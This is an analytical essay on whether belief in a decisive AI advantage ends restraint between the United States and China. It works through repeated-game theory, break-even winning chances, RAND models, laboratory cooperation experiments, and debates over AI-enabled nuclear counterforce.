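# Does belief in a decisive AI advantage give restraint between rival powers an end date?

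## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

Restraint between rival powers means that each holds back from an activity that would give it an advantage, expecting the other to do the same. In artificial intelligence (AI), the two powers that matter most are the United States and China. Both governments want the wealth and military strength that AI may bring, but both would suffer if the work produced, for example, systems that escaped human control or helped a terrorist group make a pathogen. No treaty obliges either government to avoid such work, but they can hold back without one if each expects the other to respond to a breach. Game theorists call a breach, whether open or secret, a defection.

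The general idea goes back at least to Thomas Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist who argued in 1960 that rivals with a shared interest in avoiding a bad outcome can end up restraining themselves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) applies a version of this idea to AI, modeling two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop. Once the more advanced firm gets too far ahead of safety research, both firms face a chance of a disaster that ends their profits. If that danger is high enough, self-interest keeps the firms at a safe pace, and the threat that both will race later can give them a reason not to race now. If the danger is low, both race. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. Fudenberg and Koh write about companies, though they think the results might also apply to competition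 between the United States and China.

In that model, the game ends only in a disaster that strikes both players. A common objection to restraint adds an ending in which one player wins. The strongest version of the argument is that each government holds back because it fears what the other will do later, and a decisive lead in AI would remove that fear. If the first country to build very advanced AI gains a lead so large that no rival can ever again hurt it or refuse it anything, it has no later response to fear. The round in which a government can take that lead is then the last one that counts, and nothing holds it back in that round. Its rival can work this out too and has every reason to take the lead one round sooner, which gives the first government a reason to move sooner still. Restraint therefore fails in the last round or earlier.

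Even if neither government would abuse such a lead, each still has to consider what happens if the other gets it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a writer who imagines a rival building the system in secret and then turning it on: "There's no mutually assured destruction. They win and you lose." The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* likewise expects deterrence to fail in a strict winner-takes-all race.

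### Repeated play and the last period

The usual model of restraint between rivals is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hold back or defect. Suppose, for illustration, that each gets three points if both hold back and one point if both defect, and that a lone defector gets five while the other gets nothing. If the players meet only once, defecting scores more whatever the other does. It gets five points instead of three if the other holds back, and one instead of none if the other defects. So both defect and get one point each, when they could have had three. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts with the United States and China in a one-shot game of this kind, which ends in mutual sabotage, although cooperation would give the most economic growth.

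Repeating the game can make restraint the better choice. Suppose the players meet every year with no end in sight, and each holds back until the other defects, then defects forever. A player who defects this year gains two points once and loses two points in every year that follows, which is not worth it for anyone who cares about next year nearly as much as this one. How strongly these future losses deter defection depends on the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. Impatient leaders have a low discount factor, and so do leaders who doubt that there will be a next round.

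A last period is the final round of a repeated relationship, after which nobody can punish a breach. If both players know in advance that year ten is the last period, both will defect that year. Each then knows in year nine that the other will defect next year regardless, so neither can reward cooperation or punish defection, and both defect in year nine too. The same reasoning runs back to year one, so in theory a last period that both players foresee is enough to prevent cooperation in every round.

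Players do not always follow the theory. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), language models played repeated games with a fixed chance of ending after each round. When that chance was 75%, Google's Gemini defected unconditionally, as the theory recommends, while OpenAI's model cooperated unconditionally. Language models are poor stand-ins for governments, but this split is a reason not to assume that players will choose the move with the highest payoff.

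A larger difference between the textbook game and AI is that an AI race has no fixed end point. Goldstein and Salib (2025) raise this objection to their own comparison, in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, of the contest to a footrace in which the winner collects $50 million and the loser is shot. The game would end when one side succeeded, and success is uncertain. What matters is therefore the winning chance, *q*, which is the probability a government gives to gaining a decisive advantage by defecting before its rival can respond. If *q* were 1, defecting would be certain to succeed. If *q* were one in a thousand, a government that defected would be giving up the benefits of restraint for a very small chance of winning. The break-even chance, *q\**, lies somewhere in between, and above it defecting looks better than continued restraint. People who call AI a one-shot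 game, as *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) in effect does when it describes a "permanent Prisoner's Dilemma", have assumed a high *q* without arguing for it.

### What would count as decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the winning position a "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mateusz, in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes him defining it as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". That is a high bar, but the definition leaves open, among other things, whether the holder must be willing to use its advantage. Later writers have tightened the wording. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines the advantage as having effective countermeasures against every possible move by the opponents. *Evaluating Decisive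 Strategic Advantage* requires the ability, and the plausible political will, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while the holder keeps developing its own.

An advantage ends the restraint that comes from fear of future punishment only if it permanently prevents the rival from retaliating. A lead that protects its holder for three years only delays the punishment. A "decisive advantage" therefore has to mean a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on every rival permanently, and many advantages that people call decisive fall short of that. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner draws a comparison with the Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost over 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability,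 could matter as much. That may be true on a battlefield, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and its government stayed in power for twelve years after the defeat.

A leader in AI could try to reach a decisive advantage by disarming its rival or by outgrowing it. Disarming means destroying, disabling or blocking the rival's nuclear forces so that the rival cannot retaliate. The obstacle to disarming is the rival's secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage only if it undermines a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly.

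Outgrowing a rival does not require attacking it. AI speeds up the leader's economy, the proceeds pay for better AI, and the gap widens until the rival's refusal no longer matters much. Goldstein and Salib say a contest like this has "momentum" because each further step ahead is worth more than the last. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a possible version in which AI systems replace human workers one for one and give a single country an economic lead that it might then turn into stable control.

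The two routes to a decisive advantage differ in speed. A disarming strike, if it worked at all, would work quickly. Outgrowing a rival takes years, during which the rival keeps its missiles, spies and laboratories. Anyone who believes only in the second route therefore has to explain why the rival wouldn't use them to stop the leader or catch up.

### Fact, belief, and belief about the rival

People who argue about the AI race often confuse three questions: whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether a government believes that it can win one, and whether it believes that its rival believes this. Mateusz usefully splits the first question in two, because an advantage might be achievable in principle but out of reach in the present situation and on a timescale that would justify the investment.

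The slide matters because governments act on belief. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), written with Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that the actual rate and consequences of progress matter less for stability than what decision-makers expect of them. Whether an advantage was decisive may also stay in dispute long after the event. In *Superintelligence 7*, KatjaGrace's 2014 reading group on Bostrom's book, one commenter suggested that the American atomic monopoly after 1945 may have been a decisive advantage that the United States declined to use. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing a huge part of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. A government cannot settle such a question in advance if people still dispute it some seventy years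 later.

A false belief in a decisive advantage can end restraint just as a true one can. Suppose leaders in one capital think their laboratories are a year away from software that can find every missile submarine their rival has at sea. The software will never do this, but they must decide this year based on what they believe now, and if the prize looks big enough they abandon restraint. The rival notices and starts racing too. When the software fails, neither side has won and restraint is gone. Mateusz expects a race based on a mistaken premise to end similarly, with two powers in a stand-off like the nuclear one, neither holding a decisive advantage and both worse off.

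The third question arises if the same leaders instead know that the software cannot work, but learn that the rival's leaders believe their own version will. They then expect the rival to defect, which weakens their own reason for holding back. Goldstein and Salib go further, warning that merely anticipating a rival's leap could lead either country to start a war now rather than face a stronger enemy later. Conversely, if the software would work but nobody suspected it, restraint would continue unaffected.

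Formal models can hide the possibility that a government misreads its rival. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that two countries tend to accelerate when the perceived benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk of hurrying. They are right to base this result on perceptions, but their basic game gives both countries the same perceptions, so it leaves out such misreadings.

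### The links behind the winning chance

The winning chance looks like a single number, but several things must all go right for a defector to win:

- Capability: the defector must build AI that really could disarm or outgrow the rival.
- Duration of the lead: the rival must stay behind for long enough.
- Conversion: the defector must turn its technical or economic lead into political control over the rival.
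- No response in time: the rival must fail to catch up, sabotage the project or use force before the lead becomes decisive.

Critics dispute different links in the argument. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives reasons to doubt the first two: progress may come in steps too small for any one of them to be decisive, robotics may be too slow to turn ideas into weapons, and a competitor that can steal a model need not fall far behind. In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo paraphrases and then disputes the objection that other projects will always be only slightly weaker than the front-runner and that coalitions will form against it. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the same volume as Mueller, disputes the conversion link. He thinks neither new weapons nor a more productive economy lets one state take control of another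 that has well-protected nuclear forces.

Any one of these doubts can be enough to make the overall probability small, because the probabilities of the four links multiply. A government that gives each link an 80% chance gets about 41% overall. At 50% each, the result is about 6%. With three links at 90% and one at 5%, it is below 4%, and more confidence in the three strong links barely raises it. Someone persuaded by Fearon's argument about conversion could accept all the believers' other claims and still arrive at a small *q*.

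Sceptics can also reach too low a number by multiplying the probabilities of the links as if they were independent. AI strong enough to disarm a nuclear power would probably also weaken the rival's attempts at sabotage, so each probability has to assume that the earlier links have held. Disarming a rival and outgrowing it are also separate chains. One can fail while the other holds, and a government's total chance of winning can be as high as the sum of the two.

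The first step is to calculate how high the chance of winning must be before defection becomes the better choice, because a high threshold would make many disputes about the links irrelevant. The second is to assess each link on its own evidence. The third is to find out what Washington and Beijing believe, which is a different kind of inquiry because leaders may have a hunch about the whole without ever having estimated the parts. Once both governments' beliefs are known, the last step is to ask which combinations of beliefs would end restraint.

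## When an expected end undoes restraint

How much an expected end weakens restraint depends on what brings the end about. Two rivals may both know the date of the last round, they may know only that the end could come in any year, or one of them may end the contest by defecting and winning. The belief that the first country to build very advanced AI wins for good describes the third case, but people often argue from it as if both governments knew the date.

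This example uses the same payoffs as before, with each round lasting a year: three points each for joint restraint, one each for joint defection, and five for a lone defector, whose rival gets nothing. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured what restraint on AI is worth to Washington or Beijing. The exact thresholds therefore matter less than what raises or lowers them.

### A last round that both sides can see

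Suppose both governments know that restraint can last exactly three years. Neither can punish a breach in year three, so both defect, as they would if they met only once, and get one point each.

In year two, both governments know that year three will bring them one point whatever they do now. Including that point, defecting still scores more than restraint, by six to four if the rival holds back and by two to one if it defects. In year one, the remaining two years are worth two points regardless, so defecting again scores more, by seven to five or three to two. Each government ends up with three points over the three years, when joint restraint would have given it nine.

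Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. It works the same way for ten years or a thousand, because every step adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison. A high discount factor doesn't change the result, because however much a government cares about the future, nothing in that future depends on what it does today.

The conditions are strict, however. Both governments must know a latest possible date for the end of the relationship, though not the exact date. Each must also be sure that the other knows it and will reason backward from it all the way to the present. If both were certain that the relationship could not outlast 2040, then 2040 would be the last round if they got that far, and they would reason backward from there.

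### An end that may come in any year

Suppose there is no date by which the relationship must end, only a chance *h* each year that it ends for reasons neither government controls. An accident might strike both countries, for example, or a third power might overtake them. The relationship lasts into the next year with probability 1 − *h*, so a government that gives next year a weight of *d* has an effective discount factor of only *d*(1 − *h*).

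As before, the threat that supports restraint is permanent defection after a single breach. Game theorists call this grim trigger, and it is the harshest threat available. A government that always holds back gets three points a year, worth 3/(1 − *d*). One that defects gets five points now and one a year afterwards, worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). With *d* at 0.9 and no random end, that is 30 points against 14. Holding back is worth at least as much as defecting whenever the discount factor is at least one half. With a random end, the discount factor becomes 0.9(1 − *h*), which falls below one half when *h* passes about 0.44.

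Restraint can survive a chance of ending as high as 44% a year, at which the relationship would last a little over two years on average. At a 10% chance a year, holding back is worth 15.8 points and defecting 9.3. If neither government's conduct changes how good or bad the ending would be, the ending adds the same amount to both totals and doesn't affect which choice is better.

The threshold depends on the payoffs and on how long a rival takes to notice a breach, which the example puts at one year. If a lone defector got ten points instead of five, restraint would fail once *h* passed about 0.14. With no random end, a defector who collects five points a year until caught would have to hide the breach for seven years to gain from cheating.

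### An end that defection can bring about

A decisive advantage differs from an accident because one government's defection can bring it about. A defector gets its five points this year. With probability *q*, the winning chance, it then gains lasting control over its rival, which is worth *W*. With probability 1 − *q* the bid fails, the rival retaliates, and both defect forever. Restraint holds if

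3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*[*qW* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *d*)].

With *d* at 0.9, the left side is 30. On the right, permanent joint defection is worth ten points, so the right side comes to 14 + 0.9*q*(*W* − 10). Setting the two sides equal gives the break-even chance:

*q\** = 16 / (0.9 × (*W* − 10)), or about 17.8 / (*W* − 10).

| Value of lasting control (*W*) | The same value as points per year, forever | Break-even chance (*q\**) |
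|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.09 |

A *W* of 50 means that the winner can exploit its rival every year as thoroughly as a lone defector does in a single year. If control over a rival is worth no more than that, restraint should survive unless a government puts its chances of winning at nearly even or better. At a *W* of 200, a one-in-ten chance is enough to break it. Below about 28, no chance is high enough, because even certain victory would be worth less than continued restraint. So the claim that AI ends restraint depends on a large prize as well as a real chance of winning it.

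Patience usually helps sustain restraint in repeated games, but it does little here. If the prize stays at ten points a year and the discount factor rises from 0.9 towards 1, the break-even chance rises only from 0.20 to about 0.22. A patient government cares more about future punishment, but it also cares more about future control, and the two effects nearly cancel out. Among leaders who believe they can win, those who think in decades are therefore not much safer partners than those who think in election cycles.

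The consequences of a failed bid matter more. In the formula, failure means a return to ordinary rivalry, worth ten points. If failure left the defector with nothing, the break-even chance at *W* = 100 would rise from 0.20 to 0.28. If the defector lost 100 points, as it might in a war, the break-even chance would be about 0.64. A government that expects its rival to attack rather than lose therefore has another reason to hold back.

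However, the formula assumes that the rival will never make a bid of its own, since it credits a government with three points a year forever for holding back. Suspicion of the rival makes restraint less valuable and so lowers the break-even chance.

### Two models from RAND

Abraham and colleagues model two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. A country that accelerates puts less effort into reducing risk. By assumption, exactly one country gets AGI, and the game then ends. Restraint in this model means choosing the slower pace, since neither country ever stops.

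Their condition for restraint uses these symbols:

- *A* is the payoff to the country that gets AGI first, and *B* is the payoff to the other.
- *x* is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still gets there first when its rival accelerates. It is below one half. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.
- *c* is the cost that both countries bear when AGI arrives if either of them accelerated, for example because nobody can control the system.
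- *p* is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round.
- *C*, *D* and *F* are what a country earns from ordinary AI progress in a round without AGI: *C* if both go at the baseline pace, *D* if both accelerate, and *F* if it alone accelerates.

If the countries choose only once and (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. This product is what a country gains by improving its odds of being first. When *c* is greater, each country wants to do whatever it expects the other to do, so it is stable for both to go at the baseline pace or for both to accelerate.

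With repeated rounds, the countries can use grim trigger, so that a single breach makes both accelerate until AGI arrives. Rearranged so that the losses from a breach stand on the left and the gains on the right, the condition for restraint is

*c* + [*p*/(1 − *p*)](*C* − *D*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*F* − *D*).

A country that breaks restraint raises the danger for everyone, including itself, and gets *D* instead of *C* in the remaining rounds. In return, it gets a better chance of being first if AGI arrives this round, or one good round of ordinary returns if it doesn't. One set of example values is *A* = 100, *x* = 0.25, *c* = 5, *C* = 3, *D* = 1 and *F* = 5.

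| Chance of no AGI in a round (*p*) | Payoff for coming second (*B*) | Loss from a breach | Gain from a breach | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 23 | 5.6 | holds |
| 0.5 | 20 | 7 | 12 | fails |
| 0.5 | 70 | 7 | 5.75 | holds |

In the top row, the loss is 5 + 9 × 2 and the gain is 0.1 × 0.25 × 80 + 0.9 × 4. All three rows would be prisoner's dilemmas if the countries chose only once, so restraint survives in two of them only because the game repeats. The top two rows differ in how soon the countries expect AGI, which is ten rounds away on average at *p* = 0.9 and two at *p* = 0.5. Believing that AGI is close weakens restraint because the countries expect little time for punishment. With *B* at 20, restraint fails once the chance of AGI arriving in a given round passes about 32%.

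The bottom row shows how much restraint depends on *B*, which is what a country gets from adopting AGI after its rival has built it. A larger *B* means that the technology spreads or that the winner can't do much with its lead. At *p* = 0.5, restraint holds as long as *B* is above 60. The gap between *A* and *B* in effect measures how decisive the advantage is, and it can be any size. Someone can agree that there will be a race with one winner and still expect restraint to hold, if they think the runner-up will do well enough.

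Abraham and colleagues require *B* to be greater than zero. This rules out the outcome that most worries believers in a decisive advantage, in which the loser ends up under the winner's control and would have been better off if nobody had built AGI. The formula still works if *B* is negative. At *p* = 0.8, restraint holds comfortably with *B* at 20 (a loss of 13 against a gain of 7.2). With *B* at −100 it just fails, because the gain rises to 13.2 while the loss stays at 13.

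One limit of this model is that acceleration changes who gets AGI first but not when it arrives, because *p* stays the same whatever the countries do. In that respect the end is like an accident that could happen in any year. If accelerating also brought AGI closer, a defector would shorten the time in which its rival could punish it, and the condition would probably be harder to meet. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that *p* may change as knowledge accumulates. They also note that punishment works only if each country can detect the other's breach, which their formula assumes.

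Philip Root's 2026 paper for RAND begins with the one-shot game of mutual sabotage and adds complications one at a time. He brings in "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, then repeated play, then the possibility of a preemptive strike. Each of them makes the competition between the United States and China worse. This is surprising for repeated play, because repetition is what allows cooperation in the textbook game. A possible explanation is that later rounds contain a prize that would put the winner beyond punishment, but that is an inference from the order in which he adds the complications. Root's last version adds dangers that build up over time and fall on both countries, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI to others. Only these could create the conditions for cooperation, which in his model takes the form of support for nonproliferation. His result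 agrees with Abraham and colleagues on the role of *c*, the shared cost, in that fear of a common disaster can lead to restraint when fear of the rival can't.

### What people do when they know the end

Players who know when a repeated prisoner's dilemma will end mostly don't defect from the first round, although backward induction predicts that they will. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, re-analyzed data from five earlier experiments with 340 players. By their last game, only 13 or 14% of players cooperated in round one if the game had two rounds, compared with 67 to 93% if it had ten.

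Four economists, David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson, offered an explanation in 1982 by dropping the assumption that each player is certain of the other's motives. Suppose that a player in a ten-round game thinks the rival might be a reciprocator, who holds back at first and then copies the other player's last move. Against a reciprocator, holding back for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 32 points, while defecting from the start earns 14. If the rival turns out to defect every time, a player who holds back in the first round loses one point compared with defecting from the start. Holding back at first is therefore worthwhile if the chance of meeting a reciprocator is above one in 19, or about 5%. A selfish rival can work this out too, and has good reason to behave like a reciprocator until the end is near. In their model, both players then hold back in all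 but the last few rounds.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Embrey and colleagues describe an experiment by James Andreoni and John Miller in which some players had a 50% chance of facing a computer that copied their previous move. Those players cooperated the most, as the theory predicts. But when Caleb Cox and colleagues showed players how their partners had behaved in earlier games, cooperation went up, even though this information should have removed the uncertainty the theory relies on.

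Normann and Wallace (2004), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, varied how the game ends. They put 80 students into pairs, with ten pairs for each of four endings. They told one group that the game would last 22 rounds, and another only that it would last at least 22. For the other two groups, the game continued after round 22 with a fixed probability, one in six for one group and five in six for the other. In theory, restraint could last only in the five-in-six group.

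Over the first 22 rounds, players who knew when the game would end held back 42% of the time, and those who knew only its minimum length held back 51% of the time. With random endings, the rate differed little between the low and high probability, at 60% and 61%. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant, but that is weak evidence of no effect, because each group had only ten pairs and the pairs varied widely. Among those who knew the end, one pair held back at every opportunity and another only once in 44 choices. Cooperation clearly dropped in the last three rounds among players who knew when the game would end, and no comparable drop occurred in the other groups.

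Dal Bó (2004) found a stronger effect in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*. His players cooperated significantly more in games with a random ending than in games of fixed length. The most likely reason the results differ is experience, since Dal Bó's players played many games and Normann and Wallace's pairs played one. In *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma* (2012), the published version of their study, Normann and Wallace similarly suggest that people may need to repeat the whole game before backward induction has much effect. They also report that longer games produced significantly more cooperation.

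Early experiments conflicted on whether players learn to defect earlier. In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, Selten and Stoecker (1986) had 35 people play 25 games of ten rounds each. Experienced players cooperated until shortly before the end, but the average round in which they intended to defect fell from 9.2 in game 13 to 7.4 in game 25. Andreoni and Miller found the opposite: players first defected later as they gained experience.

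Embrey and colleagues ran a new experiment that largely explains the conflict. New York University undergraduates played 20 or 30 games, each with a new partner. Games lasted four rounds in some sessions and eight in others, and players knew the length in advance. Joint restraint earned each player 51 points, while defecting alone earned 63 for players given a mild temptation and 87 for those given a strong one.

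Over the session, players increasingly cooperated until a chosen round, or until their partner defected, and then defected for the rest of the game. This rule fitted 60% of play in the first game and 85% in the last. Learning it made early rounds more cooperative, because players stopped defecting at random. But players also began choosing earlier rounds to defect. In the eight-round games with mild temptation, the most common round for cooperation to break down moved one round earlier for every ten games played. Whether experience seems to help or hurt cooperation therefore depends on which effect is stronger.

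Their results for the later games of a session show how much the payoffs matter:

| Game | Held back in round one | Held back in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Four rounds, strong temptation | 20% | 3% |
| Four rounds, mild temptation | 45% | 4% |
| Eight rounds, strong temptation | 57% | 4% |
| Eight rounds, mild temptation | 88% | 3% |

Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs for the games in the two middle rows so that, in either game, a player needed to be about 41% confident that a partner would reciprocate for holding back to be worthwhile. Over the whole session, cooperation in round one did not differ significantly between the two games, although the eight-round game needs twice as many steps of backward induction. Players evidently held back in the longer game because there was more to gain, not because the reasoning was too hard for them. The break-even formula uses the same comparison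 of value and risk, which is some reason to trust its general shape.

The players in that experiment were students who played for at most $34.70. They also saw every move their partner made, while a government may not find out about a rival's secret program for years. Cooperation wore down because the players repeated the same game dozens of times, but governments will go through the AI race only once. That would suggest that a known end does less damage between states than in the laboratory. But governments decide in groups and employ people to think several moves ahead. In an experiment by John Kagel and Peter McGee, which Embrey and colleagues also discuss, teams defected earlier than individuals and their cooperation unraveled faster, though it did not disappear.

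The laboratory games also leave out what makes AI worrying, the possibility that one player could defect, win and put an end to the punishment. The experimenters or a random device decided when each game ended. The nearest equivalent is the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue. A player earns more by stopping than by continuing and having the other player stop next, but both gain if they keep going. Backward induction predicts that the first player will stop at once. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey found in 1992 that fewer than 10% did so, even after ten games. This suggests that people will pass up a sure gain from ending a relationship when continuing it is worth more. We can't infer much from it about how people would act when the prize is as large as lasting control, or when they expect to be at the other's mercy if they wait too long.

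The experiments support the narrower claim that a known end leads players to defect close to it, more reliably than an uncertain end does. Restraint does not collapse at once, even when the end is certain and only a few rounds away.

### Mistaking a possible end for a known one

Backward induction applies only if there is a latest date by which the game must end. The usual mistake in arguments about AI is to treat any possible end as a known last round, and to conclude that because someone will eventually build decisive AI, the game is finite and both sides should defect now. This doesn't follow if "eventually" comes with no latest date. A relationship with a 10% chance of ending each year will certainly end at some point, but restraint is still much the better choice in every year until it does.

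A more careful version sets an outer limit, for example that decisive AI must arrive by 2060 if it is possible at all. Backward induction then applies in principle, from 2060 back to the present. But it works only if both governments agree on the limit, are certain of it, and trust each other to follow more than thirty steps of reasoning. The students needed far fewer steps and still held back for most of the game.

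Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive is not enough to sustain restraint, however. If a government believes today that its winning chance, *q*, is above the break-even chance, *q\**, it has reason to defect today. That decision doesn't depend on backward induction or on knowing when the race would otherwise have ended. To show that restraint is safe, one has to show that *q* is below *q\**.

Both arguments apply when the chance of winning changes over time. Suppose both governments put it at 1% today, far too low to justify a bid for a prize of 100, but expect it to pass the break-even chance of 20% as the technology improves. If they both expect this in 2032, that year is the last round. Each knows that the other will defect then whatever happens before, so in theory restraint also fails in 2031 and every earlier year. If they expect it to happen at some point but see only a 10% chance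 of it in any given year, the case is much closer to one with a random end, and restraint can last until the year it happens.

The same is true of Abraham and colleagues' model when the payoff for coming second is 20. If both countries knew in advance the year in which *p* would drop from 0.9 to 0.5, restraint would end well before that year, because neither would have reason to expect the other to reciprocate. A shared, specific forecast of when AI will become decisive is therefore more dangerous to restraint than a vague belief that it will.

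## Could an AI leader disarm a nuclear rival?

Disarming a rival is the faster of the two routes to a decisive advantage. It means defeating the rival's secure second strike, the forces that could still retaliate after an attack. Nuclear powers protect these forces largely by having more than one kind. The United States has missiles in hardened silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. Russia and China keep some of their missiles on trucks that can move around the country. Britain, however, relies on submarines alone.

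In an interview that the career-advice group 80,000 Hours published in March 2026, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could destroy all the rival's weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the command and communications networks that carry the order to retaliate. Or it could build missile defenses that stop whatever the rival launches.

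An attacker would probably combine strikes on launchers, disruption of communications and missile defence. Disrupting communications for an hour gives the attacker more time to find hidden launchers, and interceptors can shoot down missiles from the few launchers a strike misses. So a sceptic has to show that all three would fail when used together, which is harder than showing that each would fail alone.

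### Why falling costs might matter

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large AI lead could make a disarming strike realistic by the mid-2030s. By his account, an attacker has to do six things at the same time:

- Keep the rival from launching on warning, which means firing its missiles when its sensors report an attack and before any warhead lands.
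- Find and destroy its submarines.
- Find and destroy its mobile launchers.
- Destroy all its silos.
- Intercept any missiles that survive.
- Overcome the nuclear taboo, the reluctance of leaders to use nuclear weapons at all.

He thinks these requirements have protected deterrence because they are too expensive to meet, though physically possible. He measures the problem by the cost-exchange ratio, which is the cost of neutralizing each extra weapon divided by the cost of building it. If a missile costs $1 million and its interceptor costs $10 million, the defender spends ten dollars for every dollar its rival spends. If the interceptor cost only $100,000, the ratio would reverse.

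Pimpale expects AI to lower the price by automating the design, testing, paperwork and management that make up much of the cost of aerospace hardware. He cites the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48% of their money on research and development and 21 to 22% on administration. The remaining 31 to 51% covers the physical work, office work and purchased parts needed to make and launch the product.

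These figures support a smaller saving than his example needs. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, costs would fall to between a third and a half of their present level. His headline forecast is a tenfold cut, which would bring a $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Reversing the ratio as he describes would take a hundredfold cut. Pimpale has reasons to expect a larger saving than the accounts show. Purchased parts also include engineering work. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can sell for over $100,000 although its components may cost a few thousand. Defense products also carry extra costs for documentation and security clearances. But a hundredfold cut would probably also need much cheaper manufacturing, and he says his forecast does not depend on progress in robotics.

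The ratio also depends on the rival's costs, which Pimpale assumes stay the same because the rival lacks the AI to reduce them. That assumption fits Russia, which has no significant AI industry, much better than it fits China. Pimpale's longer version of the argument, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, puts the American lead over China at about seven months and says that it could easily reverse. If Chinese engineers have AI nearly as good as the Americans', Chinese missiles become cheaper too, and the ratio hardly changes.

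### Silos and mobile launchers

Silos are the easiest targets because their positions are known, though destroying one takes almost a direct hit. Missiles have become accurate enough to make this a serious threat. Pimpale cites work by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, and expects that more precise missiles with much smaller warheads could cut the deaths from a strike on nuclear forces from millions to tens of thousands. He counts this as a way past the nuclear taboo, though a leader might not see it that way.

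Silos have been under threat for decades. According to Pimpale, a secret American study in 1983 found that, under generous assumptions, a new type of missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The Soviet Union could still have retaliated with its other forces, or by launching the silo missiles before the American warheads arrived. A land-based missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China.

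An attacker would therefore have to shorten that time or confuse the rival's warning system. Pimpale thinks both are possible, although he considers it unlikely that anyone could hack a warning system outright. Relying on quick launches also risks starting a war over a false alarm. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, recalls that a Soviet system reported an American attack in 1983, and that war may have been avoided only because the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a malfunction.

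Mobile launchers are harder to attack because the attacker has to find them first, and AI would probably help most with that search. American satellites, aircraft and signals intercepts probably already collect more data than human analysts can examine. China drives its launchers through Beijing in public parades, so there are plenty of pictures to train software on. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy accepts that AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search and strike.

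Lalwani replies that hiding launchers is cheap. The rival can cover roads with netting, build dummy launchers, and move the real ones at night or under cloud. A paper by Thomas MacDonald, then at Carnegie, describes such countermeasures, many of which need no advanced technology. Horowitz adds that after finding a truck, the attacker has to pass on its location and hit it before it moves, and do the same for every other truck.

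Disarming a nuclear rival is much harder if the rival expects an attack. Pimpale points out that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers at garrisons in peacetime, where they are as easy to find as silos. He therefore considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind. The launchers scatter once a crisis begins, so an attacker would have to prepare without alarming the rival.

The United States has no mobile launchers, so its land-based missiles are easier for China to target than China's are for the United States. But China has fewer weapons to attack with. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on AI and deterrence, puts the Chinese arsenal at about 600 warheads, which would have to cover silos, bomber bases and large areas of ocean.

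### Submarines

Submarines are the hardest forces to find. Seawater blocks nearly all radar and other electromagnetic signals, so navies mostly search by sound, but modern submarines are very quiet. In 2009 a British and a French nuclear submarine collided in the Atlantic.

Pimpale thinks satellites could change this. A moving submarine leaves a surface wake that radar satellites can detect in certain conditions, and satellites with lasers might detect even a stationary submarine in clear weather. Satellites would reveal a submarine's position only temporarily, so underwater drones would have to follow it. The drones cannot yet operate well enough on their own, but he expects AI to improve them. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028.

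Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, doubts that detecting wakes by radar would work against missile submarines, which patrol deep and slowly. He accepts that radar can sometimes detect a wake, but finds no available evidence that it can reliably search the open ocean for submarines. Most of his argument concerns the search itself and would apply to better sensors too.

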